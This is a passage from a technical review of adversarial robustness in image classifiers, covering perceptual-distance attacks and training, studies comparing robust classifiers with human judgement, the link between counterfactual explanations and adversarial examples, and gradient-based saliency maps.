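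LPA still does better than the L2 attack when people notice the two about equally often. At its small budget, LPA had a detection rate of 14% and a success rate of 76.5%, while the L2 attack had a detection rate of 12% and a success rate of 59.0%. This gap in success rates is much smaller than the one between 98.4% and 59.0% in the table.

### Accuracy against attacks not seen in training

The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 at the medium budgets. "All five" is the share of photographs that the classifier labelled correctly under all five attacks that don't use LPIPS. In the LPA column, the budget is measured with AlexNet. An ordinary classifier labelled 89.1% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but at most 2.4% under any of these attacks.

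| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Against L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT, own features | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

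PAT more than doubled the best previous result against all five attacks without training on any of them. It does better than L2 training against the attacks that move or recolour the picture, and about equally well against the L-infinity, L2 and JPEG attacks. This pattern fits Laidlaw and colleagues' explanation that attacks people notice at similar rates have similar LPIPS distances but very different norms. One LPIPS ball of moderate size can therefore cover these attacks, while a norm ball would have to be huge to do so.

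The paper also reports average accuracy against attacks not seen in training, but this average overstates PAT's gain. For most of the classifiers trained against a single attack, it seems to count the attack used in training as a zero. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L2, for example, scored 39.5%, 7.8% and 53.5% on the other three attacks. The average of these scores is 33.6%, but the paper prints 25.3%, almost exactly their sum divided by four. On ImageNet-100, the same correction raises the average for L2 training from 31.5% to 39.2% and reduces PAT's lead from 15 points to 7. The "all five" column doesn't depend on this average.

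The results also depend heavily on the budget. Adding the missing projection on CIFAR-10, which kept training images within an LPIPS distance of 0.5, cut the share of images that withstood all four attacks from 21.9% to 5.8%. Reducing the budget to 0.4 without the projection had almost the same effect. L2 training reached 4.0%, so on this measure most of PAT's advantage on CIFAR-10 came from training images that exceeded the stated limit. The paper has no such test on ImageNet-100, where PAT with AlexNet features beat L2 training on unaltered photographs and on the five attacks together.

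PAT was designed to resist changes within an LPIPS ball, but LPA reduced its accuracy to 2.4% (last column of the table). The choice of network for the distance explains part of this. In another test on ImageNet-100, a PAT classifier kept 39.6% accuracy when the distance limit was computed from its own features, but 4.2% when it was computed from AlexNet's, with budgets chosen to be roughly equivalent. A classifier can apparently learn to resist attacks under one version of LPIPS and remain vulnerable under another. This can't fully explain the result, though, because the version trained with AlexNet features did no better.

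### What the training costs

PAT with the classifier's own features lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet-100 photographs from 89.1% to 72.6%, so the classifier made about two and a half times as many mistakes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 82.4%, and to 71.6% with AlexNet features and a larger budget. Training against L2 attacks lowered accuracy nearly as much on ImageNet-100 and somewhat less on CIFAR-10, to 85.0%.

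PAT's extra training time over ordinary adversarial training is modest. A ten-step attack takes 20 passes through the network under a norm and 32 under self-bounded LPIPS, but PAT saves some of this time by skipping images that the classifier already gets wrong. The reported training times are about 12 hours on one graphics card for CIFAR-10 and about five days on four cards for ImageNet-100. The obvious alternative, training against several attacks at once, took four times as long as PAT on CIFAR-10. Its best version resisted the four attacks together about as well as PAT with the classifier's own features (21.4% against 21.9%).

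PAT also made classifiers more robust to ordinary damage such as noise, blur, fog and compression. Averaged over 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet-100 photographs, the PAT classifier lost 37% as much accuracy as AlexNet, compared with 41% for the L2-trained classifier and 55% for a normally trained one.

Rony and colleagues later found fooling images at much smaller LPIPS distances than LPA did, so LPA's search was not the strongest available. Ghazanfari and colleagues and Seidler and colleagues showed that a search can also find images for which LPIPS itself gives misleading distances. Laidlaw and colleagues' claim that their threat model closely matches the set of invisible changes now looks too strong. These later tests examined the distance and the search. They leave open how well the main result, that the robustness gained by training with LPIPS carries over to other attacks, would hold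 up if other researchers tested it.

### Whether robust classifiers judge as people do

Some evidence suggests that classifiers whose answers stay stable under small image changes may also have learned to sort images more as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which images altered to steer an adversarially trained network also shifted people's answers or the activity of neurons in monkeys. Working with digits and thumbnails, Golan and colleagues (2020) made images on which an ordinary and a robust classifier disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust one.

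When Golan and colleagues set two robust classifiers against each other, though, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images. Reznik and colleagues got round this by searching only among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates object-like pictures from a list of random numbers and a category. For two classifiers f₁ and f₂ and two labels A and B, they minimised

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

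which is close to zero only if the first classifier is confident of A and the second is confident of B. An evolutionary search adjusted 130 numbers that went into BigGAN, so it needed no gradients. The four main classifiers were ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L. They make six pairs, and with 56 ordered pairs of labels and three images for each combination, the search produced 1,008 images.

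Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, with ten people judging each image. They chose between the two labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. On images made so that a classifier would disagree with one of the others, ViT-B matched people's choices 48.6% of the time, Swin-L 49.3%, ConvNeXt-L 50.8% and ResNet-101 51.3%. The majority choice among the other participants matched these same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did similarly on images where all ten people agreed, matching them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

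These numbers partly follow from the design. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so a person's choice matches exactly one of them, and the four rates must average about 50%, as they do. Any single rate could still have been high. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9%, and the other three would then have averaged less than 40%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four stands out as human-like. A rate "at chance" does not show that a robust classifier's decisions are unrelated to how people sort images.

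Images designed to make other classifiers disagree avoid this constraint. The four matched people on 64.6% to 72.0% of those images. Another seventeen robust classifiers that were not used to make the images matched people 60.7% to 73.2% of the time. On average, these seventeen agreed with a participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the seventeen, Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust classifiers agreed with people more.

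All four main classifiers were trained under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, so the study doesn't test perceptual training. It also has no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so it can't show whether adversarial training made these networks' responses more or less like people's. The results aren't failures of robustness in the technical sense, because the training objective only constrains the classifier within a small ball around each training photograph, and the generated pictures lie outside any such ball.

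### The size of a class, as the network sees it

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), looks at the same unconstrained territory by asking how large it is. For each category, they consider all images to which a network gives a probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from random static and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over with the participation ratio,

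(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along D independent directions. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If one of the three has four times the variance of the other two, it drops to 2.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the region for each category spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a category spread over about 10. This is linked to adversarial examples because a region that fills nearly every dimension passes close to every image, including photographs of other things. In a simple model, each dimension that the region lacks adds about 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random image, so a 20-dimensional region would be at an expected squared distance of roughly 500.

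Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions. The most robust networks still had about 250, far above 10. Nearly all the samples looked like static to people, but a few from the most robust networks, in the categories with the fewest dimensions, were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

Salvatore and colleagues take this to mean that robustness requires regions about as narrow as people's. The correlation is striking, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, ordinary networks routinely give 90% confidence, while robust ones typically give only 60% to 70% to photographs they label correctly, so a 90% threshold selects a more extreme part of a robust network's region. Second, the comparison with people is uneven because it sets everything the network accepts against a collection of photographs. People would accept far more images than that, including the same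 photographs with a little noise added.

The trend that Salvatore and colleagues found is compatible with Reznik and colleagues finding none. Salvatore and colleagues included networks with no robustness, whereas Reznik and colleagues tested only highly ranked ones. Adversarial training may bring a network somewhat closer to human judgement, but further gains in robust accuracy may then make little difference.

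### Robustness benchmarks in 2026

Both 2026 papers take their classifiers largely from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and their robustness scores from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The attack budget is still an L-infinity norm rather than a perceptual distance, set at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. In Salvatore and colleagues' set, one of the strongest CIFAR-10 networks has a robust accuracy of 71%. Swin-L correctly classified 79.7% of a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs before the attack and 62.3% after it. Robust accuracies are upper limits, since a better attack might find adversarial images that AutoAttack misses.

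Laidlaw and colleagues' human study offers a rough check on these budgets. On photographs, people noticed L-infinity changes of 4/255 only a little more often than they imagined a difference between identical images, but they noticed changes of 8/255 in 39% of pairs. The ImageNet budget should therefore let in few pictures that people would label differently. Its weakness is the other error. The classifier that scored 55.7% under this budget fell to 0.5% when the attacker could also choose from four other kinds of change, and a ranking based on the L-infinity norm alone would not reveal that. (ReColorAdv, which people noticed fairly often, is one of the four, but the L2 attack alone brought the score down to 3.7%.)

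Laidlaw and colleagues propose testing against LPA as a stand-in for many attacks, because the classifiers that resisted it best also did best against the others. Ranking classifiers this way would require a smaller budget than theirs, since at 0.5 every classifier they tested on ImageNet-100 scored between 0% and 2.4%, which is too narrow a range to separate them well. It would also require using the same network to compute LPIPS for every classifier, because a PAT classifier's score depended heavily on that choice.

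## Counterfactual explanations and the choice of distance

When applied to images, the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed for counterfactual explanations can return an adversarial example, which changes the classifier's answer but shows a person nothing informative. They suspected two causes. One is that the distances used in attacks favour tiny changes spread over many pixels, whereas a useful explanation changes a few things that a person can recognise. The other is that the altered images may be ones that could never occur.

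If they were right, a better distance and a restriction to realistic images should be enough to turn an attack into an explanation, but others have disputed this.

### What separates an attack from an explanation

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, compares two ways a person could get a loan from an automated system. From an explanation, she might learn that she would have got the loan with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. In an attack, she might claim two more pets than she has, because she probably won't have to prove it. Both changes reverse the decision, so the reversal alone doesn't distinguish an explanation from an attack.

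In his view, the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual can be classified correctly or incorrectly. A classifier of handwritten digits that is always right therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals. For instance, the closest image to a 3 that gets another label might be a similar-looking 9 that really is a 9.

He also thinks that closeness matters more for explanations. If f is the classifier, d the distance and x the original, his definitions amount to this:

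counterfactual: f(x′) ≠ f(x), and no other input with a different answer is closer to x

adversarial: f(x′) ≠ f(x), d(x, x′) < ε, and f(x′) is not the true label of x′.

A counterfactual explanation can mislead if it changes more than it needs to, whereas an attack still works even if an image closer to the original would have worked too. Suppose a higher salary alone would have secured a loan, but the applicant receives an example with both a higher salary and a different gender. She would reasonably conclude that her gender had counted against her, even if it made no difference.

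These definitions don't fully solve the puzzle, because an invisible perturbation may well be the closest change that gives a different answer, and it then satisfies both. Freiesleben adds that a counterfactual becomes an explanation only when someone presents it in a way "understandable to a human agent". Two photographs that look identical hardly meet that condition, but understandability is a third requirement, which doesn't follow from the true label or the distance.

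According to Freiesleben, Browne and Swift (2020) hold that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ in whether a person can understand the change in human terms. A list of pixel values and a list of salaries and debts are the same kind of mathematical object, but only the entries in the second mean something to an applicant. On this view, a poorly chosen distance produces less relevant explanations, but they are still potential explanations. Realism doesn't distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples either, because attackers can fool classifiers with physical objects.

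Freiesleben objects that some attacks change meaningful features, as the lie about the pets does, and that some researchers have produced meaningful counterfactuals directly from images. This is a good argument against using meaning to define the difference between attacks and counterfactuals. It is less effective as a reply to the original puzzle, where the trouble is that nobody can say what changed in the altered photograph.

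### When the two searches return the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the algorithms themselves. They assumed that near the original input the classifier's score is approximately linear, f(x) = w · x + b, and that the distance is based on the L2 norm. If the score has to rise by m to reach the target, Wachter and colleagues' method then changes the input by

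m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²),

where λ is the weight on the distance. Carlini and Wagner's attack also moves the input along w, as does DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest point where the label changes.

With f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the score at (0, 0) is −5. DeepFool changes the input by (0.6, 0.8) to bring the score to zero. The counterfactual method makes almost the same change when λ is small, and Carlini and Wagner's attack makes it when the weight on its loss is 0.2. The paper gives λ = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1) for an exact match. This seems to be a mistake, because in the example that value produces only 96% of the required change in score, and the match becomes exact only as λ approaches zero.

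Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on three datasets of personal records, covering income, bail and credit. For each person, they ranked the features by how the explanation changed them and again by how the attack did, then correlated the two rankings. In their tabulated results for income and bail, the average correlation between Wachter and colleagues' method and the two attacks was between 0.88 and 0.97.

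These results show how similar the searches for counterfactuals and adversarial examples are when they use the same distance. The proof uses L2 for both, although Wachter and colleagues had argued that explanations should use a different distance. The proof also doesn't depend on the true label, so it is compatible with Freiesleben's distinction. The same changed input can be a legitimate counterfactual for one person and an adversarial example for another, depending on the right decision for each.

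### From pixel norms to SSIM

Researchers have often used L0 or L1 distance to get explanations that change only a few features, since both can favour such changes. This works well for a loan application, where each feature has its own meaning, but a single pixel has no such meaning. In images, the result can be a scatter of strongly altered pixels, as seen in L1 attacks.

CERTIFAI, a method that Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh published in 2020, uses SSIM for images instead. It runs an evolutionary search and defines the distance as

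d(x, x′) = 1 / SSIM(x, x′).

The distance is 1 for identical images and 2 when SSIM falls to 0.5. When SSIM is positive, the distance ranks images in the same order as 1 − SSIM. But it grows without limit as SSIM falls toward zero, and it is negative when SSIM is negative. The one-pixel stripes and their shifted copy, with an SSIM of −0.996, would be at a distance of −1.004, which is less than the distance between identical images. Natural photographs should seldom cause this problem, because few pairs have a negative SSIM.

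CERTIFAI also measures robustness by the distance to counterfactuals. Freiesleben argues that this will not work for tabular data such as loan applications. His distinction suggests caution with images too, because a nearby counterfactual is not necessarily a sign of weakness. For example, a classifier that correctly tells a 3 from an 8 must change its answer when someone adds a short pen stroke.

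### Why a better distance may not help

A perfect perceptual distance would be zero for any change that nobody can see and positive for any change that a person could learn from. If an invisible change fools the classifier, a search for the closest image with a different label would therefore always choose it, even though it is useless as an explanation. The search returns such changes more reliably as the distance gets better at reflecting what people can see.

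Freiesleben raises a version of this objection. He considers measuring distance between features near the end of a network, which may correspond to parts of objects, instead of between pixels. Some of these features respond to several unrelated things, so a distance between them could be hard to justify. Since many adversarial examples look almost identical to their originals, a well-justified distance should also be small for them. He therefore suspects that the distance is only part of the problem, and that the classifier has not learned the robust concepts people use to tell objects apart.

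His explanation of why images are so prone to the problem supports this. The training photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and photographs from different categories are usually far apart. A search for a nearby image in another category will therefore probably find one unlike anything in the training set, where the classifier's output is unreliable. A better distance can change which of these images the search finds, but it doesn't correct the classifier's outputs.

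### Searching only among plausible images

One remedy is to limit the search to images that could plausibly occur. Researchers call this set the data manifold and picture it as a thin curved surface in the space of all pixel arrays. They approximate it with a generator g, a network that turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. An encoder does the reverse and finds a code for an existing photograph. The search then changes the code instead of the pixels:

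minimise over z: d(x, g(z)) + λ · loss(f(g(z)), y′),

where y′ is the desired label. Changing one pixel on its own is usually impossible in this search, because a change to the code affects the fur, the lighting or the shape of a face all at once.

The generator restricts the images that the search can return, but the classifier can still mislabel them, for example when a realistic cat differs slightly from every cat in its training set. The natural adversarial attack exploits such errors by searching latent codes for adversarial examples, while C-CHVAE searches latent codes for explanations. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two methods have the same objective if they use the same generator and encoder and C-CHVAE can change every feature. Their proof and experiments concern tabular data, but the equivalence doesn't depend on what the generator produces. Restricting a search to plausible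 inputs is therefore not enough to make its result an explanation.

The restriction can also fail. A generator learns to make realistic images from codes drawn from a particular distribution, but a search may reach codes that were rare or absent in training, which can produce a distorted face or a leaf with an odd spike.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that a better distance can solve the problem after all, if it measures changes along the data manifold. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), derives its distance from a robust classifier and searches for a path of images from the original to the counterfactual. A geodesic is a path that is locally the shortest under a given measure of length, like the route of a long flight over the Earth's curved surface.

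The robust classifier is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3. It serves only to measure distance, and the classifier to be explained is a different network. For a small change v to an image, the squared length is

Σₖ (1/Nₖ) · ‖Jₖv‖².

Here Jₖ is the matrix that turns a small change in the pixels into the resulting change in layer k's activations, and Nₖ is the number of activations in that layer. Dividing by Nₖ keeps large layers from dominating. The formula resembles vᵀMv, the one for small changes under LPIPS, but it uses a robust network and no learned weights.

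The search works with latent codes, so the program must also measure the length of a small change u to a code. It calculates how u changes the generated image, then measures that change with the formula above. This measure of length is called a pullback metric because it is carried back from images to codes. Two changes to a code may have the same numerical size but very different lengths if one barely affects the image and the other turns a cat's head.

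### The two phases of the search

PCG starts with the original image and a real photograph from the target category, for example a cat and a dog. It encodes both and places evenly spaced codes on the straight line between them, usually dividing it into ten steps. The first phase keeps the two ends fixed and adjusts the codes in between for 200 steps to minimise the energy of the path,

E = (T/2) · Σᵢ Σₖ (1/Nₖ) · ‖hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ))‖²,

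where T is the number of steps in the path and hₖ gives the activations in layer k.

Squaring the differences penalises sudden jumps. Suppose a single activation has to rise from 0 to 1 over ten steps. The energy is 5 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.5 if it rises by 0.1 at each step, and 5 if it rises all at once. The lowest-energy path spreads the change evenly and avoids detours.

The second phase lets the endpoint of the path move. For 300 steps, the program minimises E + λ · loss(f(g(z_T)), y′), where z_T is the last code on the path. λ starts at 0.0001 and is multiplied by five every 50 steps, so the target label gradually becomes more important. At the same intervals, the program finds the images on the path that already have the target label, makes the one closest to the original the new endpoint, and fills in the shortened path with new codes. This moves the dog image closer to the original cat image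 while the classifier still labels it "dog".

The energy is at least half the squared straight-line distance between the path's endpoints in the robust network's activation space. The second phase therefore uses a version of Wachter and colleagues' objective with an added penalty for uneven or indirect paths.

### How PCG compared with other methods

Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on animal faces (AFHQ), human faces (FFHQ) and healthy and diseased leaves (PlantVillage). The classifiers were based on VGG-19, and the generators were StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. The four other methods also search latent codes. REVISE uses a pixel distance, while VSGD follows the classifier's gradient without using a distance. RSGD and RSGD-C correct each step with a pullback metric, which RSGD bases on pixels and RSGD-C bases on the last layer of the classifier being explained.

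The table gives the average distance between the original image and its counterfactual for animal faces with StyleGAN2. The two feature distances are computed with networks that were not used in the search. The units differ between columns, so distances can only be compared within a column.

| Method | L1 | L2 | Ordinary features | Robust features | LPIPS | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
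| REVISE | 1.20 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | 0.85 | 98% |
| VSGD | 1.31 | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 92% |
| RSGD | 0.85 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 0.61 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 0.93 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 94% |
| PCG | 0.79 | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 95% |

REVISE ranks first under L2 and fourth under every other distance. The same reversal occurs for human faces, where REVISE has an L2 distance of 0.32 and PCG 0.72. REVISE's lead under L2 is expected because it minimises a pixel distance. PCG's lead under robust features has a similar cause, since the robust network that guided PCG had the same kind of training as the different robust network used for scoring.

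The feature distances also use a formula meant for small changes. They multiply the whole difference between the two images by derivatives taken at the original, but the change from a cat to a dog is a large one. LPIPS compares the two images' activations directly, so the LPIPS results are more convincing evidence for PCG.

PCG's images also resembled the target category more closely by network-based measures. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of a network's features over two collections of images, and is lower when the collections are more similar. PCG scored 8.3, and the next best method, RSGD-C, scored 12.7. With features from a robust network, the scores were 9.1 and 28.3. Zaher and colleagues also measured how much closer each counterfactual was to its 16 nearest neighbours in the target category than to its 16 nearest neighbours outside it. The average margin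 was 0.74 for PCG, between 0.03 and 0.05 for the two RSGD methods, and negative for the other two methods.

A search on a 512 by 512 pixel image takes 3.4 minutes on an H100 graphics card, compared with 1.6 minutes for VSGD and 5.7 for RSGD. The result depends little on the starting photograph. When searches for the same cat started from photographs of 15 different dogs, the final images differed from one another about a fifth as much, measured by LPIPS, as random pairs of dog photographs do.

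### What the ablations leave open

PCG differs from the other four methods in its starting point as well as its distance. It starts from a real member of the target category, whereas the others start from the original image. If the original image shows a cat and the target category is dog, a search from a dog towards the cat is likely to reach images that still look like dogs first, whereas a search that starts from the cat is likely to reach adversarial examples first. Separating the effect of the starting point from that of the distance would require running PCG with an ordinary network's features or starting another method from the dog. The paper compares four metrics side by side only for the first phase, where the robust metric gave the smoothest transitions in the researchers' own examples.

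Changing the layers had a much smaller effect than changing the method. With only early layers of the robust ResNet-50, the robust FID was 12.2, and with layers from all depths it was 7.1. Even the weaker version was far ahead of the best competitor's 28.3. This would be expected if the starting point accounted for much of the gain, though it is also what one would expect if almost any layer of a robust network worked well. (The main results give 9.1 for the same default settings, and a margin of 0.74 where the layer comparison has 0.42. The paper doesn't explain either difference.)

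The smoothness figures are also hard to interpret. The average LPIPS change per step was 0.07 along PCG's path and 0.51 along a straight line between the same two codes. But the original and the counterfactual were only 0.24 apart on average in the main results, so an average step along the straight line would have had to change the image about twice as much as the original differed from the counterfactual.

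Zaher and colleagues also tried changing the classifier instead of the distance. When they ran VSGD, which has no distance term, on a robust classifier, the robust FID fell from 39.7 to 16.6 and LPIPS from 0.89 to 0.41. PCG with an ordinary classifier reached 9.4 and 0.23, so making the classifier robust closed about three quarters of the gap on both measures. This supports Freiesleben's suspicion that much of the trouble comes from what the classifier has learned. Switching to a robust classifier does not help someone who needs to explain an ordinary one, because the explanation would apply only to the replacement.

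### Does PCG refute Browne and Swift?

Zaher and colleagues accept Browne and Swift's point that realism can't separate explanations from attacks, because adversarial examples exist on the data manifold, but they reject the claim that no distance can separate them. In their account, the robust metric assigns large distances to changes along brittle directions, so the search avoids adversarial examples and makes meaningful changes.

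The formula seems to imply the opposite for the changes that matter most. A robust network's activations hardly react to a faint adversarial perturbation v, so Jₖv is close to zero in every layer, and the metric gives v a length close to zero. The metric assigns a large distance to a change when the robust network reacts strongly to it, which is a reason to expect large distances for visible distortions. An invisible change that fools only the ordinary classifier would have a small distance, and it could give the second phase a lower total than any change that produces a convincing dog.

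An experiment on λ gives slight evidence that this happens. With λ fixed at 0.0001, only 37% of the endpoints kept the target label. Zaher and colleagues measured distances on a set of examples that kept it under every setting. With λ at 0.0001, the average LPIPS distance of these examples from the original was 0.05, less than for the faintest adversarial noise in the RAID collection. Such a small change seems unlikely to turn a cat into a recognisable dog, even if some of the originals were already close to the classifier's boundary. These images also had the worst FID of any setting, 11.8, so as a group they looked least like the target category. With the growing λ that PCG normally uses, 95% kept the label and the LPIPS distance was 0.21.

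PCG probably avoids most adversarial examples because of where its search starts and how soon it stops. The paper's claim is consistent with this, since it is that a robust metric succeeds when the search is "guided appropriately", which is weaker than claiming that the choice of distance is enough by itself.

The metric also contains some of the meaning that Browne and Swift consider essential. The robust network learned from labels that people gave the ImageNet photographs, so a distance that depends on it reflects some human judgements about what matters in a picture. If this distance produces explanations rather than adversarial examples, one could conclude that a suitable distance is enough, or that meaning makes the difference and a trained distance is one way to supply it.

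The metric may also lose its meaning over long distances, as Zaher and colleagues acknowledge. The robust network's training covered changes with an L2 norm of 3, which, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alter each value by about 2 steps out of 255. A path from a cat to a dog is far longer. The researchers also limit their claims to searches of a generator's latent codes and did not compare PCG with methods based on diffusion models, another kind of image generator. No people judged the images, so the evidence that the changes are meaningful comes from networks and the researchers' own examples.

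### Medical scans and the distance threshold

A realistic counterfactual can hide which features the classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier detects tumours by a bright smudge that has nothing to do with disease. A generator trained on real scans might produce a convincing tumour together with the smudge, and a doctor would think the classifier had detected the tumour itself. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, therefore avoid generators. They want to know what small change makes the classifier detect disease, whether or not a doctor would see that change as evidence of it.

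Their program starts with a scan that the classifier labels healthy and uses L2 distance to find the closest scan labelled diseased. For each diseased scan, a tool called ReX has already found a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the label when the rest of the image is masked. The program places a small rectangle at the corresponding position in the healthy scan and moves the pixel values inside it, step by step, towards values from that set. If the label doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. Finally, it smooths the edges.

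A counterfactual counts as successful only if

f(x) ≠ f(x′) and d(x, x′) < t,

where t is a threshold. Kelly and colleagues varied t and repeated the test with L1, L2, 1 − SSIM and LPIPS. They used 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled healthy. They compared their method with GANterfactual, which uses a generator, and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. They also tried simply pasting the chosen pixels from the diseased image into the healthy one.

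On brain scans, the version with "complete" explanations, whose pixels are both sufficient and necessary for the label, did best at small thresholds. It succeeded on 85% of scans at a threshold of 0.25 for LPIPS or 0.2 for 1 − SSIM. It succeeded on 67% of skin lesions at thresholds of 0.48 and 0.21, respectively.

The ranking of methods depends partly on the distance measure. GANterfactual changed the label of most brain scans, but it scored zero under L1 and L2 because every image it produced was farther from the original than the largest threshold tested. That threshold was the 99th percentile of the distances between different images in the collection, so even replacing a scan with a random other one would nearly always have been close enough. The paper reports no such complete failure under SSIM or LPIPS. The leading method's position seems to depend more on the threshold than on the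 distance measure. On skin lesions, GANterfactual, MoPaDi and simple pasting all overtook it once larger changes were allowed, often by replacing most of the lesion.

This way of scoring doesn't distinguish explanations from attacks. An ordinary adversarial attack would probably score better than all these methods, since it changes the label with a much smaller perturbation. On ImageNet, for example, the median LPIPS distance for Rony and colleagues' attack was less than a twentieth of the 0.25 threshold. The new method is more informative than such an attack because an auditor can trace its pixel values to a particular image and to the pixels that the classifier relied on there.

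The study also illustrates Freiesleben's criterion. One of the brain scans shows a real tumour that the classifier missed. A small change to the scan changes the classifier's output to "tumour", which is correct, so the altered scan is not an adversarial example. The same change to a healthy scan could produce a false alarm, and the altered scan would then be an adversarial example. The auditor may learn the same thing about the classifier in both cases.

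### The smallest visible change as an explanation

An invisible change explains nothing, so one could instead ask for the smallest change that a person can see. This rules out the invisible perturbations that the perfect distance prefers, but adversarial noise also becomes visible when it is strong enough. The closest permitted image might then be the original covered in barely visible noise, and a person would notice a change without being able to name anything that had changed.

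Larger, more recognisable changes create the problem in Freiesleben's loan example. When PCG turns a cat into a dog, it changes the ears, muzzle and fur together, though the ears alone might have been enough to change the classifier's decision. The viewer can't tell which changes mattered, and so may learn more about what dogs look like than about how the classifier works. A smaller change would make it easier to isolate the cause, but it is also more likely to be meaningless.

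An image may also have several equally close counterfactuals, such as one that changes the ears and another that changes the fur. Wachter and colleagues proposed showing people more than one. PCG tends to reach similar images from different starting points, which makes its explanations more consistent but may hide other changes that would have altered the classifier's answer.

Research on how people explain things to one another suggests that they look for more than closeness. Freiesleben cites a review by the psychologist Ruth Byrne (2019), which found that people tend to imagine alternatives that add something rather than remove it, involve actions within someone's control, and reveal a cause. An image distance includes none of these preferences, which also depend on who is asking. A patient may want to know what sign of disease would have changed the result, while an engineer may be more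 interested in a meaningless patch that changes it.

Finding out whether counterfactuals help people requires an experiment with people. One could show several groups counterfactuals for the same classifier, using a different distance for each group, and then ask everyone to predict the classifier's outputs on new images. A distance that produced better explanations should lead to better predictions, especially of the classifier's mistakes. Neither 2026 study includes such a test. Zaher and colleagues collected no new data from people, and Kelly and colleagues leave the question of whether clinicians consider their images useful to future work.

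## Saliency maps, surrogate models and proved explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows the viewer a second image, while many other explanations only mark the parts of the original that mattered most to the classifier. To find those parts, a program still has to change the image or calculate the effect of changing it, and the result depends on which changes the program treats as equally large.

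### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture the same size as the original, in which brighter pixels matter more. Mucsányi and colleagues define how much a pixel matters by the effect of an infinitesimal change to that pixel alone. A program runs the classifier once forwards and once backwards to get the gradient of the predicted category's score, then adds up the absolute values for red, green and blue at each pixel. It clips the largest 1% of the sums and scales the rest to run from 0 to 1. Without the clipping, a few extreme pixels could leave the rest of the map almost black.

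This procedure implicitly relies on a distance, because it treats a step of a given size as comparable at every pixel. Suppose a grey picture has one pixel in clear sky, with a gradient of 4, and one in foliage, with a gradient of 3. The sky pixel ranks first. But suppose the smallest change a person can see is 0.01 in the sky and 0.03 in the foliage, where the texture hides smaller changes. A change of that size moves the score by 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 at the sky pixel and by 3 × 0.03 = 0.09 at the foliage pixel, so the foliage pixel ranks first when steps are measured by visibility.

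The direction of the gradient also depends on the metric, as the earlier calculation of the steepest step showed. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I* (2013) explains that a norm treats moves in some directions as small and moves in others as large.

Without a metric, the gradient depends on how the image file stores brightness. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) points out that a metric's matrix changes with the coordinates so that its results stay the same, a correction the plain gradient lacks. Image files store roughly the square root of the light intensity. Suppose a dark pixel is stored as 0.2 with a gradient of 3, and a bright one as 0.8 with a gradient of 4. Dividing each gradient by twice the stored value gives the gradient per unit of light, which is 3/0.4 = 7.5 for the dark pixel and 4/1.6 = 2.5 for the bright one. The dark pixel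 now ranks first, although the picture and the classifier are the same.

The right ranking depends on what the map is for. A map measured in visible steps shows where a barely noticeable change could move the score most, so it is useful for finding weak spots. It is less suitable as an explanation because it favours textured areas, where viewers have the most trouble seeing what changed.

### Gradients that look like objects

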